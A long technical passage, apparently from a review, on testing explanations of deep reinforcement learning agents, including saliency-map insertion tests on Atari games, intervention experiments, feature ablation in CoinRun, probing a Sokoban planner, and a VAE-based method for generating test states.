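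Huber and colleagues began the insertion test with a frame in which they had replaced every pixel. They then restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those that the saliency map ranked highest. After each step, they recorded the network's output for the action the agent chose in the original frame. A good ranking should make the output rise quickly, which makes the area under its curve large.

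Suppose the original Q-value is 8 and a frame has only four groups of pixels. Restoring the groups in one map's order gives Q-values of 6, 7, 8 and 8, which average 7.25, or 0.91 of the original. Another map's order gives 0, 1, 2 and 8, which average 2.75, or 0.34 of the original. A deletion test instead removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures whether the Q-value falls rapidly. Huber and colleagues did not use this test because it was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps.

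They measured the Q-value and the advantage separately, dividing each Q-value by that of the original frame but leaving the advantage as it was. They ran every test with black replacement pixels and again with random ones. They used maps with random rankings as a baseline. The table gives the best of the original methods for each test, with standard deviations across the 1,000 states in brackets.

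| Game | Output | Replacement pixels | Best method | Score | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-value | Black | Occlusion | 3.08 (3.2) | 0.53 (0.8) |
| | Advantage | Black | SARFA | 1.70 (0.8) | 0.06 (0.3) |
| | Q-value | Random | RISE | 1.10 (2.0) | 0.85 (1.5) |
| | Advantage | Random | RISE | −0.01 (1.1) | −0.22 (1.0) |
| Breakout | Q-value | Black | LIME | 7.48 (9.6) | 2.13 (3.1) |
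| | Advantage | Black | LIME | 0.71 (1.4) | 0.07 (0.2) |
| | Q-value | Random | LIME | −0.48 (4.1) | −2.21 (2.9) |
| | Advantage | Random | RISE | 0.85 (6.1) | −0.76 (5.8) |
| Frostbite | Q-value | Black | Occlusion | 5.65 (3.1) | 0.51 (0.4) |
| | Advantage | Black | SARFA | 1.22 (0.9) | 0.16 (0.2) |
| | Q-value | Random | RISE | 0.92 (1.1) | 0.88 (1.1) |
| | Advantage | Random | Local blur | 0.38 (1.2) | 0.40 (1.2) |
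| Space Invaders | Q-value | Black | LIME | 1.11 (0.3) | 0.56 (0.1) |
| | Advantage | Black | SARFA | 0.59 (0.4) | 0.13 (0.2) |
| | Q-value | Random | RISE | −0.39 (0.4) | −1.10 (0.8) |
| | Advantage | Random | LIME | 0.87 (4.3) | 0.89 (4.2) |

With black pixels, the best method clearly beat the random maps in every game. SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, as its design suggests. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the game's score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The display helps predict the state value but is little help in choosing an action.

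With random pixels, the results were much weaker. For the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored higher than all five methods. But the lead in Space Invaders was only 0.02, and the standard deviation was about 4. Even if the 1,000 states were independent, the average for random maps would have a standard error of about 0.13. The result is therefore evidence that the methods did no better than chance on this test, but it doesn't show that random maps are better.

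The standard deviations are large in most rows because states differ greatly. In Ms. Pac-Man, some states had Q-values near 1 and others near 50, and dividing by a small Q-value can produce a huge score. A score of 3.08 implies that the partly restored frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the original, even though they contained less information. This raises the map's insertion score, but an agent that assigns a higher Q-value to a half-black screen than to the real game is probably responding to an off-distribution input. The negative scores have a similar cause, since some agents gave strongly negative outputs for the fully replaced frames.

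### The test favours methods that resemble it

Huber and colleagues noticed that occlusion and SARFA did well when tested with black pixels and badly when tested with random ones. Both methods had used black to make their maps, so the researchers made new maps using grey patches for occlusion and blurred circles for SARFA. The results in two games almost reversed.

| Map and output | Replacement pixels in the test | Maps made with black | Maps made with grey or blur | Random maps |
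|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Q-value, Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | Random | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion, Q-value, Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | Random | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| SARFA, advantage, Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| | Random | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| SARFA, advantage, Frostbite | Black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| | Random | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

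The new SARFA maps beat the random maps for the advantage in Frostbite. In Space Invaders, grey occlusion scored 1.04 against 0.89 for random maps, a small difference given the standard deviations. Grey may work well in the random test because random pixels average out to grey over a small area. It is less obvious why blur works well there, and Huber and colleagues were surprised that blurring didn't make the maps less sensitive to the choice of replacement.

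The insertion test is therefore partly circular. Occlusion with black patches finds the pixels that change the output most when blacked out. An insertion test with black pixels measures almost the same thing, except that it changes many pixels together instead of one patch at a time. A high score shows that the map predicts how the network responds to blackened frames, but not that the same pixels matter when an enemy moves or the ball changes direction.

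The tuning of the methods adds to the circularity. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings. Among those that took no more than three seconds per map, they chose the ones that did best on the insertion test itself, averaged over black and random pixels. This gave every method a fair chance, but the scores are probably better than maps tuned by eye would get. Even so, no method did well on all the tests. RISE came closest, but it scored far below the best-matched versions of occlusion and SARFA.

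Choosing a replacement that resembles a real event reduces the problem. In most Atari games, a black patch over an alien roughly simulates its absence. For an agent that must respond to movement, shifting the alien would be a more relevant test.

### Disagreement between measures of faithfulness

Image classifiers have the same problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area reveals information. If a test blanks out all the pixels of a bird, for example, the hole may still be shaped like a bird. Their method, ROAD, reduces this effect and makes different tests agree more often. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a classifier's output can fall both because the removed pixels contained information and because the damaged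 image looks strange. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), insertion, deletion and two other tests still rank the same methods differently.

Some recent studies repeat their tests with different replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose the average colour as its main replacement before the final test, then checked the results with a heavy blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and uses two kinds of replacement. Comparing replacements shows whether a ranking depends on one arbitrary choice, although two unrealistic replacements could both favour the same wrong map.

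In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the disagreement. They wrote ten measures of faithfulness in a common form and proved that, under certain conditions, one map is best on all ten. They then trained a network to produce such maps. But the proof assumes that a suitable map exists, which is not always true. Suppose removing pixel 1 lowers the output more than removing pixel 2, but the order reverses when pixel 3 is also missing. Pixel 1 then needs a higher score than pixel 2 in one case and a lower score in the other, so no single map can satisfy both. Game-playing networks probably often combine pixels in this way, because the importance of one object depends on where the others are.

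Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. They sort eight measures into three groups:

- Correspondence measures check whether the scores predict how much the output changes.
- Dependence measures check whether disturbing the marked features changes the output.
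- Retained-support measures, which include insertion, check whether the marked features are enough to keep the output high, or whether the output stays the same when the other features change.

Tests of retained support and dependence can conflict for the earlier agent that retreats from either of two enemies. A map that marks only one enemy does well on retained support but fails on dependence, because the agent still retreats from the other enemy when the marked one is removed. Both results are accurate. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should first decide what an explanation claims in a given use, then choose a measure that tests that claim. They developed this argument for prediction models and applied it to letters that explain why credit was refused, but it fits saliency maps of agents well. Someone who wants to know what would make the agent stop retreating needs a dependence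 test, which the insertion benchmark doesn't provide.

Research on reinforcement learning also uses "fidelity" for other properties. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test that removes the features an explanation marks as critical and measures how far the agent's performance falls. This test measures the combined effect of many decisions, but performance can also fall simply because the altered screen is unfamiliar to the agent. Qian and colleagues measure the percentage of states in which a readable imitation of a policy chooses the same action as the original.

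*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives a language model a written explanation of a policy for the open-world game Crafter and asks it to predict the policy's decision in a new state. It treats correct predictions as evidence that the explanation is faithful. This test penalises vague explanations, but a false explanation of the network can also lead to correct predictions, as in the earlier example of the two Pong paddles.

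### Policies that state their reasons

Some robot policies now write out their reasons before they act, and these reasons are another kind of explanation to test. In a study of automated driving, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from the policy's observed reasons and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the stated reasons to cause the action. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the policy's text, a mechanistically faithful policy must turn right, even though the camera image favours keeping the lane.

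Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires controlled changes to the text, and Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train for directly. They use consistency as a substitute. Their policy describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and outputs a trajectory. A judge checks five links $(u,v)$ between these stages, such as whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre. With $R(u,v)$ equal to 1 for a consistent link and 0 for an inconsistent one, the overall result is

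$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so one broken link makes it 0. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy would always score 1 with a perfect judge. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy could choose its trajectory directly from the image and write a matching story alongside it.

Their definition of mechanistic faithfulness is also very strict. It requires each stage to depend only on the one before, so the trajectory must follow from the named manoeuvre alone. A car that brakes for a cyclist, as its explanation states, would fail this definition because it still needs the image to determine where to stop. The insertion test for saliency maps is behavioural in the same sense, since it measures how outputs respond to inputs without following the steps in between.

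Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to judge the links and rewarded a driving policy for passing its checks. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this policy's responses were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded for accurate trajectories but not for consistency. The policy rewarded for consistency had about 4% higher average trajectory error. However, Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also judged the final results. This is circular in the same way as testing a black-patch map with black pixels. Gemini's labels did match the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples they checked, depending on the link.

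A further experiment came closer to testing causes. The researchers used Gemini to edit hazards such as falling cyclists into 66 scenes, then checked whether both the stated reasons and the trajectory responded appropriately. The policy trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes that is about five successes against three. Changing the scene also can't show whether the stated reasons caused the trajectory, because the hazard could affect each separately.

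## Do explanations drawn from saliency maps survive experiments?

A saliency map can match what the network computes and still mislead people who interpret it in terms of the game, for example as evidence that "the agent aims at the tunnel". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such explanations by changing the game and checking whether the maps changed as expected.

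### From pixels to claims about behaviour

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game as a causal chain. The game state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks, determines the pixels through a fixed drawing process. The network turns the pixels into logits, which determine the action, and the action changes the game state. A behaviour like digging a tunnel consists of many such actions.

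Blurs and patches change the pixels but leave the game state as it was. If a researcher instead moves the ball in the game state, the game draws the new frame itself. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Changes the game state | Changes the concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
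| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes, unintentionally | Moving the agent's character somewhere else |

The classification depends on the claim. Shifting the wall in Breakout keeps the tunnel but changes its position relative to the ball. An agent that recognised tunnels perfectly might still react differently after the shift because the ball would need a different angle.

Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for making claims testable: a set of concepts *X* is salient, so the agent has learned a representation *R*, which results in behaviour *B*. In Breakout, *X* is the bricks, *R* identifies a partly finished tunnel, and *B* is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. A researcher can check whether the saliency pattern persists when the tunnel moves, and separately whether the agent still aims at the tunnel.

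Many published claims are too vague to test by experiment. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious observation could refute a "misunderstanding". A testable version might predict that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies.

### How often researchers tested their claims

Atrey and colleagues found that 11 of 90 papers used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which interpreted salient regions as the agent's focus. Forty claims also offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the 30 claims based on gradient or attention maps did.

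In the appendix's list, 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper. Excluding that paper would raise the share of claims with experiments from 7% to 10%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The count covers a small literature up to 2019, though Saulières still refers readers to it for a detailed analysis of how researchers use saliency maps on agents.

Two of the three experiments come from Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They placed an extra pellet beside a path from training, and the agent ignored it and repeated its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of enemies, and the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. Both results supported the explanations drawn from the maps. The third experiment, by Rupprecht and colleagues, tested a claim about Seaquest that came from generated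 states, so it provides little evidence about saliency maps.

### Moving the Breakout tunnel

For their own experiments, Atrey and colleagues trained A2C agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar. They altered scenes using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly, and made blur, object and gradient saliency maps of the altered scenes.

The first experiment tested the popular claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. In one frame, the saliency map strongly highlighted a gap in the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in one version also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They also mirrored the bricks, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. If the highlight represented a general concept of a tunnel, it should have followed the gap, but it weakened when the wall was moved left and strengthened when the wall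 was moved right. Even mirroring everything did not produce a mirror image of the original map.

The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This means the saliency map does not support the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. But the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at every tunnel even if its logits were more sensitive to some tunnels than to others. Counting how often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have tested the agent's behaviour directly.

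The original map may also have been correct. Suppose one logit increases by 2 when bricks are missing at the right edge of the wall and doesn't respond to gaps elsewhere. Hiding a gap at the right edge changes the logit by 2, which gives a saliency score of ½ × 2² = 2. Hiding a gap on the left gives 0. Both scores are correct for a network that has learned a position-specific feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that the network recognises tunnels.

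Such features are plausible in these networks. The image-processing layers apply the same filters across the screen, but later layers can weight each position differently. If the agent nearly always tunnels in one place, a reflected wall is also off-distribution, even though the game rendered it. The experiment then shows that the agent's response doesn't generalise, but is weaker evidence about its decisions in normal play.

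*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* criticises Atrey and colleagues for relying on manual inspection both to form and to check their hypotheses. The criticism is fair for the Breakout experiment, but in Amidar Atrey and colleagues also measured saliency numerically.

### Changing the score and moving enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations for this. The agent might associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, since the game is deterministic.

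They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples of each for up to 1,000 time steps. They then compared the changes in reward with the changes in the score's saliency, both relative to normal play. The table gives the correlations, except for the first gradient entry, for which the paper lists no value.

| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
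| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed throughout the game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency followed much the same course as in normal play. Even the highest correlation for object maps, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The main text calls all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but by the listed p-values only the correlation for the fixed score, 0.041, is insignificant. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because neighbouring time steps are not independent. The correlations may also be too high, because the researchers set saliency to zero after an agent died, which is also when its reward stopped growing.

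The conclusion that saliency doesn't determine behaviour still holds. An object map measures the effect of removing the score, which may differ from the effect of showing the wrong number. However, the experiment supports the map's basic finding, since the score was salient and changing it affected how well the agent played. The map did not show how the agent used the score, and Atrey and colleagues did not decide between their two explanations.

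The last experiment tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Such a pattern would suggest that the agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means nearer enemies were more salient.

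| Enemy | Object maps, observed | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, observed | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance is not substantially related to saliency. For object maps, the observed correlations differ in sign, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. The value of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its listed p-value of 0.35.

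The results for blur maps are less clear. All five observed correlations are negative and statistically significant, but they account for only 4% to 10% of the variation. They mostly disappear when the researchers move the enemies, but the p-value for enemy 2 implies only about 115 measurements. In a sample that small, chance alone can produce correlations as large as 0.18, positive or negative, so the test could easily miss an effect as weak as the observed one.

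Distance may also be a poor measure of danger. Atrey and colleagues added the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and each enemy, but an enemy that is close by this measure may be in a passage that doesn't lead directly to the player. They didn't test whether the agent avoided the enemies they moved. The experiment is evidence against the proposed link between distance and saliency, but an agent could still be good at avoiding enemies.

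### What "exploratory, not explanatory" means

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools that can suggest explanations, but that people need other evidence before accepting those explanations. Their three case studies are enough to show that a map alone is not reliable evidence for a claim about game concepts. The studies can't show how often such claims are wrong, because they cover only three hypotheses, two games and one type of agent. The claims also weren't a representative sample, because Atrey and colleagues picked behaviours that looked atypical, interesting or popular.

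The conclusion also allows that a map may be faithful to the network and that an explanation drawn from it may be true. Beylier and colleagues designed their study partly in response to this criticism. They compared different agents on the same frames, which made an object's size or colour less likely to explain differences between the agents' maps. In the Breakout experiment described earlier, the maps correctly indicated which agents would fail when the bricks changed colour.

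In Pong, a similar test exposed a mistaken explanation. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary deep agents whose saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible way to play. They also built agents that list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as distances, and then choose an action with a readable decision tree. One tree largely ignored the ball and used the vertical distance between the two paddles.

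The researchers then discovered that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the paddle and ball have a correlation above 0.99. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The earlier example of the two Pong paddles therefore describes a real risk.

The map had correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but people could still wrongly assume that the agent relied mainly on the ball. The experiment doesn't show that the deep agents ignored the ball. Because a screen without an opponent was unfamiliar to these agents, Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent remains visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They say the results in both versions cast doubt on the maps. When they removed the opponent from the list of objects before training,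 the readable agent learned to play with or without a visible opponent, so the game doesn't require information about the opponent.

Researchers can now run many such tests quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, the tool used to make the modified Pong games. It has more than 224 variations of over 33 games, which run about as fast as the originals because HackAtari edits the console's memory. Most variations make a game simpler, so people should play them at least as well as the original. If an agent's score falls on one of these, the agent probably relied on a shortcut. To test a saliency map this way, a researcher would first have to predict from the map which variations will lower the agent's score.

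### Removing a feature from the network

Changing the game can show what an agent responds to, but not which internal features produce the response. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues identified such features and then removed them. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level each time. The agent must avoid enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the state value is roughly the probability of completing the level, discounted for delay.

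Instead of scoring pixels, they scored the activations of a hidden layer. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for observation $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so the state value is $F(A(x))$. Their method, integrated gradients, gives each activation the score

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

This method averages the gradient as all activations grow together from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the activations. The scores add up to the state value minus $F(0)$, the value with all activations at zero. For example, if $F(0)$ is 0.90 and the state value is 0.95, a coin might contribute +0.08 and a buzzsaw −0.03.

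To interpret the scores, Hilton and colleagues grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few directions and looked at the recorded image patches that activated each direction most. One responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. They then edited the next layer's weights to ignore one direction $v$, which is equivalent to multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

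where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $v$ is (1, 0), for example, activations of (3, 5) become (0, 5). The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
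| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits mostly caused the predicted failures and no others, which is strong evidence that Hilton and colleagues had labelled the features correctly and that the agent used them. The increase in failures involving enemies moving right seems to be an exception, but enemies can change direction.

Removing the feature raised buzzsaw failures by 12.39 percentage points, only 39% of the increase from making the buzzsaws invisible. Further edits raised that share to about 50% before they harmed other abilities. The network therefore had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the analysis missed. A saliency map of the screen could highlight a buzzsaw without revealing that several internal features detect it.

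Scoring internal features also explained some errors. In one frame, the state value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. An input map might have highlighted both places, but a person would still have had to guess what the network detected there.

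However, a negative score for a long wall doesn't mean that the network treats walls as bad. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so the network could produce the same 2% increase in value by adding 1% for each, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. A positive score for the coin also doesn't show that the agent pursues coins. When researchers later moved the coin, CoinRun agents still tended to run to the end of the level.

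Hilton and colleagues could identify clear features only when the agent had trained on many different levels. On average, two researchers judged 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. These ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven". The link would fit the Breakout result, though, because Breakout starts with the same wall every time, so an agent gains little from learning a concept of a tunnel that works everywhere.

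### Changing an agent's plan

Some reasons for an action don't correspond to anything visible on the screen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in simulator, but its memory layers update three times before each move. The researchers, citing Atrey and colleagues, avoided saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective.

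For each square, they instead looked in the agent's memory for two predictions: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a score $w_k^\top g$ for each answer $k$ from the 32 memory values $g$ at that square. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that received only the visible board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

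A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's memory. They added the vector $w_k$ to $g$, which raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. With $w_k = (1, 2)$, for example, the score rises by 5. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then added the vector for "never" at squares along the short route and the vector for the direction that starts the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives the success rates in percent.

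| Route changed | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | Trained | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| | Untrained | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's path | Trained | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| | Untrained | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The untrained probes sometimes diverted the agent too, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing its memory. Their results also varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. But the trained probes were much better at diverting the agent in most cases, which is good evidence that its behaviour depends on these predictions.

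A saliency map could have highlighted the boxes, walls and targets without showing which route the agent planned to take. The plan can also change while the board stays the same. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to wait five steps, it predicted its later moves more accurately. A map made during the wait might also have changed, but it would not have shown that the agent was improving a route.

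Whether the agent evaluates its plans is less certain. Writing "never" onto a square might work like placing an obstacle there, without the agent comparing the consequences of two routes. To support the view that the agent does evaluate plans, Bush and colleagues give examples in which it starts to form a short route, then switches to a longer one when the first proves impossible. They also found that the predictions emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time. These results fit planning well, but the examples are qualitative, and the researchers had to guess in advance which concepts the agent might use.

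## How can a generative model be trained to question a policy?

Atrey and colleagues tested agents in situations they had designed, such as a shifted wall or a moved enemy. Generative interrogation instead searches for observations that make the agent respond in a specified way, such as assigning a low Q-value to every action. Rupprecht and colleagues developed the method described here, circulated it in 2019 and published it at a conference in 2020. The main difficulty is restricting the search to images the game could show.

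### Why searching over pixels fails

The most direct search, activation maximisation, changes the pixels of an image. It starts from random noise, calculates the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every pixel, uses it to adjust the pixel values slightly so that the output rises, and repeats. This can produce recognisable pictures when the network is an image classifier.

A search for inputs with high Q-values can find frames that never occur in the game. The small network from the saliency examples has a Q-value of 2 × max(0, A + 2B) − max(0, 3A − 2B), where A and B are pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose both pixels belong to the same object and always have equal brightness in the game. The highest Q-value in play is then 5, with both pixels at 1. A search that can set the pixels separately reaches 5.33, with A at 0.67 and B at 1. The excess is small here because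 there are only two pixels. A DQN receives 28,224 pixel values, which gives the search far more ways to raise the output with images that don't look like the game.

Rupprecht and colleagues ran such searches on a DQN agent, using the techniques that usually help with classifiers. They smoothed the gradient, penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, blurred the image, and shifted, rotated, scaled and cropped it at random. The results were always poor, because the searches ended in fooling examples, which are images that strongly activate the network but resemble no frame of the game.

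*Understanding RL Vision* reports the same failure for an agent trained with a different algorithm on CoinRun. Pixel optimisation produced only "featureless clouds of color" beyond the network's first layer. Hilton and colleagues varied the amount of random shifting, penalised extreme colours and tried other objectives. They also retrained the agent on randomly generated sprites and on noisy images. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

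Rupprecht and colleagues think the failure occurs because the agent's features are not complex enough to rebuild a meaningful picture. Hilton and colleagues think the agent solves the game with visual shortcuts, such as picking out small configurations of pixels, which work on the narrow range of images in training but respond unpredictably to other images. The shortcut explanation fits the CoinRun evidence better, because the layer that produced clouds of colour also contained the recognisable features that Hilton and colleagues had found from recorded image patches. The layer responded to buzzsaws in real frames, but a pixel search could activate it without producing a buzzsaw.

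Choosing among recorded patches guarantees realistic images but can't produce a situation that nobody recorded. A generative model is a compromise because the search can combine elements of recorded frames in new ways but can output only images the model has learned to generate.

### Training the generator

The generator of Rupprecht and colleagues is a modified variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder $f$ compresses a frame $s$ into 100 means $\mu$ and 100 spreads $\sigma$, which describe a Gaussian distribution in the latent space. The decoder $g$ receives a point drawn from this distribution, $\mu + \sigma \odot z$, where $z$ is random Gaussian noise, and turns it into a rebuilt frame $\hat s$. The noise moves the point slightly each time, so the decoder has to learn that neighbouring points represent similar frames. A search can therefore move gradually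 from one frame to another. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(s),\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr)$$

The weights are $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ in all the experiments.

**Reconstruction.** The loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ measures how much the rebuilt frame differs from the original. A plain VAE adds up the squared differences over all pixels, which is why it leaves out the ball in Pong. Suppose the ball covers 2 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame and is brighter than the background by 1. Leaving it out adds 2 to the loss. Making the whole frame too bright by 0.02, which nobody would notice, adds 7,056 × 0.0004 = 2.8. Correcting the background therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the ball does. Squared error also encourages blur. If the latent point leaves ten separate positions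 equally likely for the ball, the frame with the lowest expected error shows a ball at a tenth of its brightness in each of them.

Rupprecht and colleagues instead weight each pixel by its share of the agent's own gradient saliency. Written out per pixel, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat s_i - s_i)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{\lvert\nabla\pi(s)_i\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert\nabla\pi(s)_j\rvert}$$

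If the two ball pixels together hold 30% of the saliency, leaving out the ball adds 0.3 to the loss, while the brightness error adds only 0.0004. The missing ball used to add slightly less than the brightness error and now adds 750 times as much. In sample frames from Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

The saliency comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones. That is less of a problem here, because the maps only determine where the generated image has to be accurate. A map that outlined every small object would also preserve the ball.

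A more serious problem is that the generator can omit whatever the agent ignores. If a Seaquest agent's output doesn't depend on divers, the saliency weights for divers are close to zero, so training hardly penalises a generator that leaves them out. If a search for dangerous states later produces no divers, the agent may not associate divers with danger, or the generator may be unable to draw them. A researcher would have to check whether the generator can rebuild recorded frames that contain divers before drawing a conclusion.

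**Agreement.** The loss $\mathcal{L}_a$ compares the agent's output $A$ on the original and rebuilt frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat s)\rVert^2$$

For example, if the Q-values are 2, 5 and 8 on the original frame and 2, 5 and 6 on the rebuilt one, the loss is 4. Multiplied by $\eta$, it adds 0.004 to the total. The differences are in units of reward, so the same $\eta$ has different effects on different agents. If one agent's Q-values and errors are ten times as large as another's, its agreement loss is a hundred times as large.

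Nguyen and colleagues used a similar constraint for image classifiers in 2016. Their generator had to produce an image that was close to the original and gave similar features in a fixed comparison network, according to Vitalab's *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2018). Rupprecht and colleagues use the agent itself for the comparison, so their generator has to preserve what affects that agent's output.

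Training sends gradients through the agent to the pixels, as the failed pixel search did, so the generator could learn to add faint patterns that produce the right Q-values even though a person sees no reason for those values. The reconstruction loss discourages such patterns, but only weakly where the saliency weights are low.

**Closeness to a Gaussian.** The last loss keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in every dimension. It uses the KL divergence, which for these distributions is

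$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\bigl(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\bigr)$$

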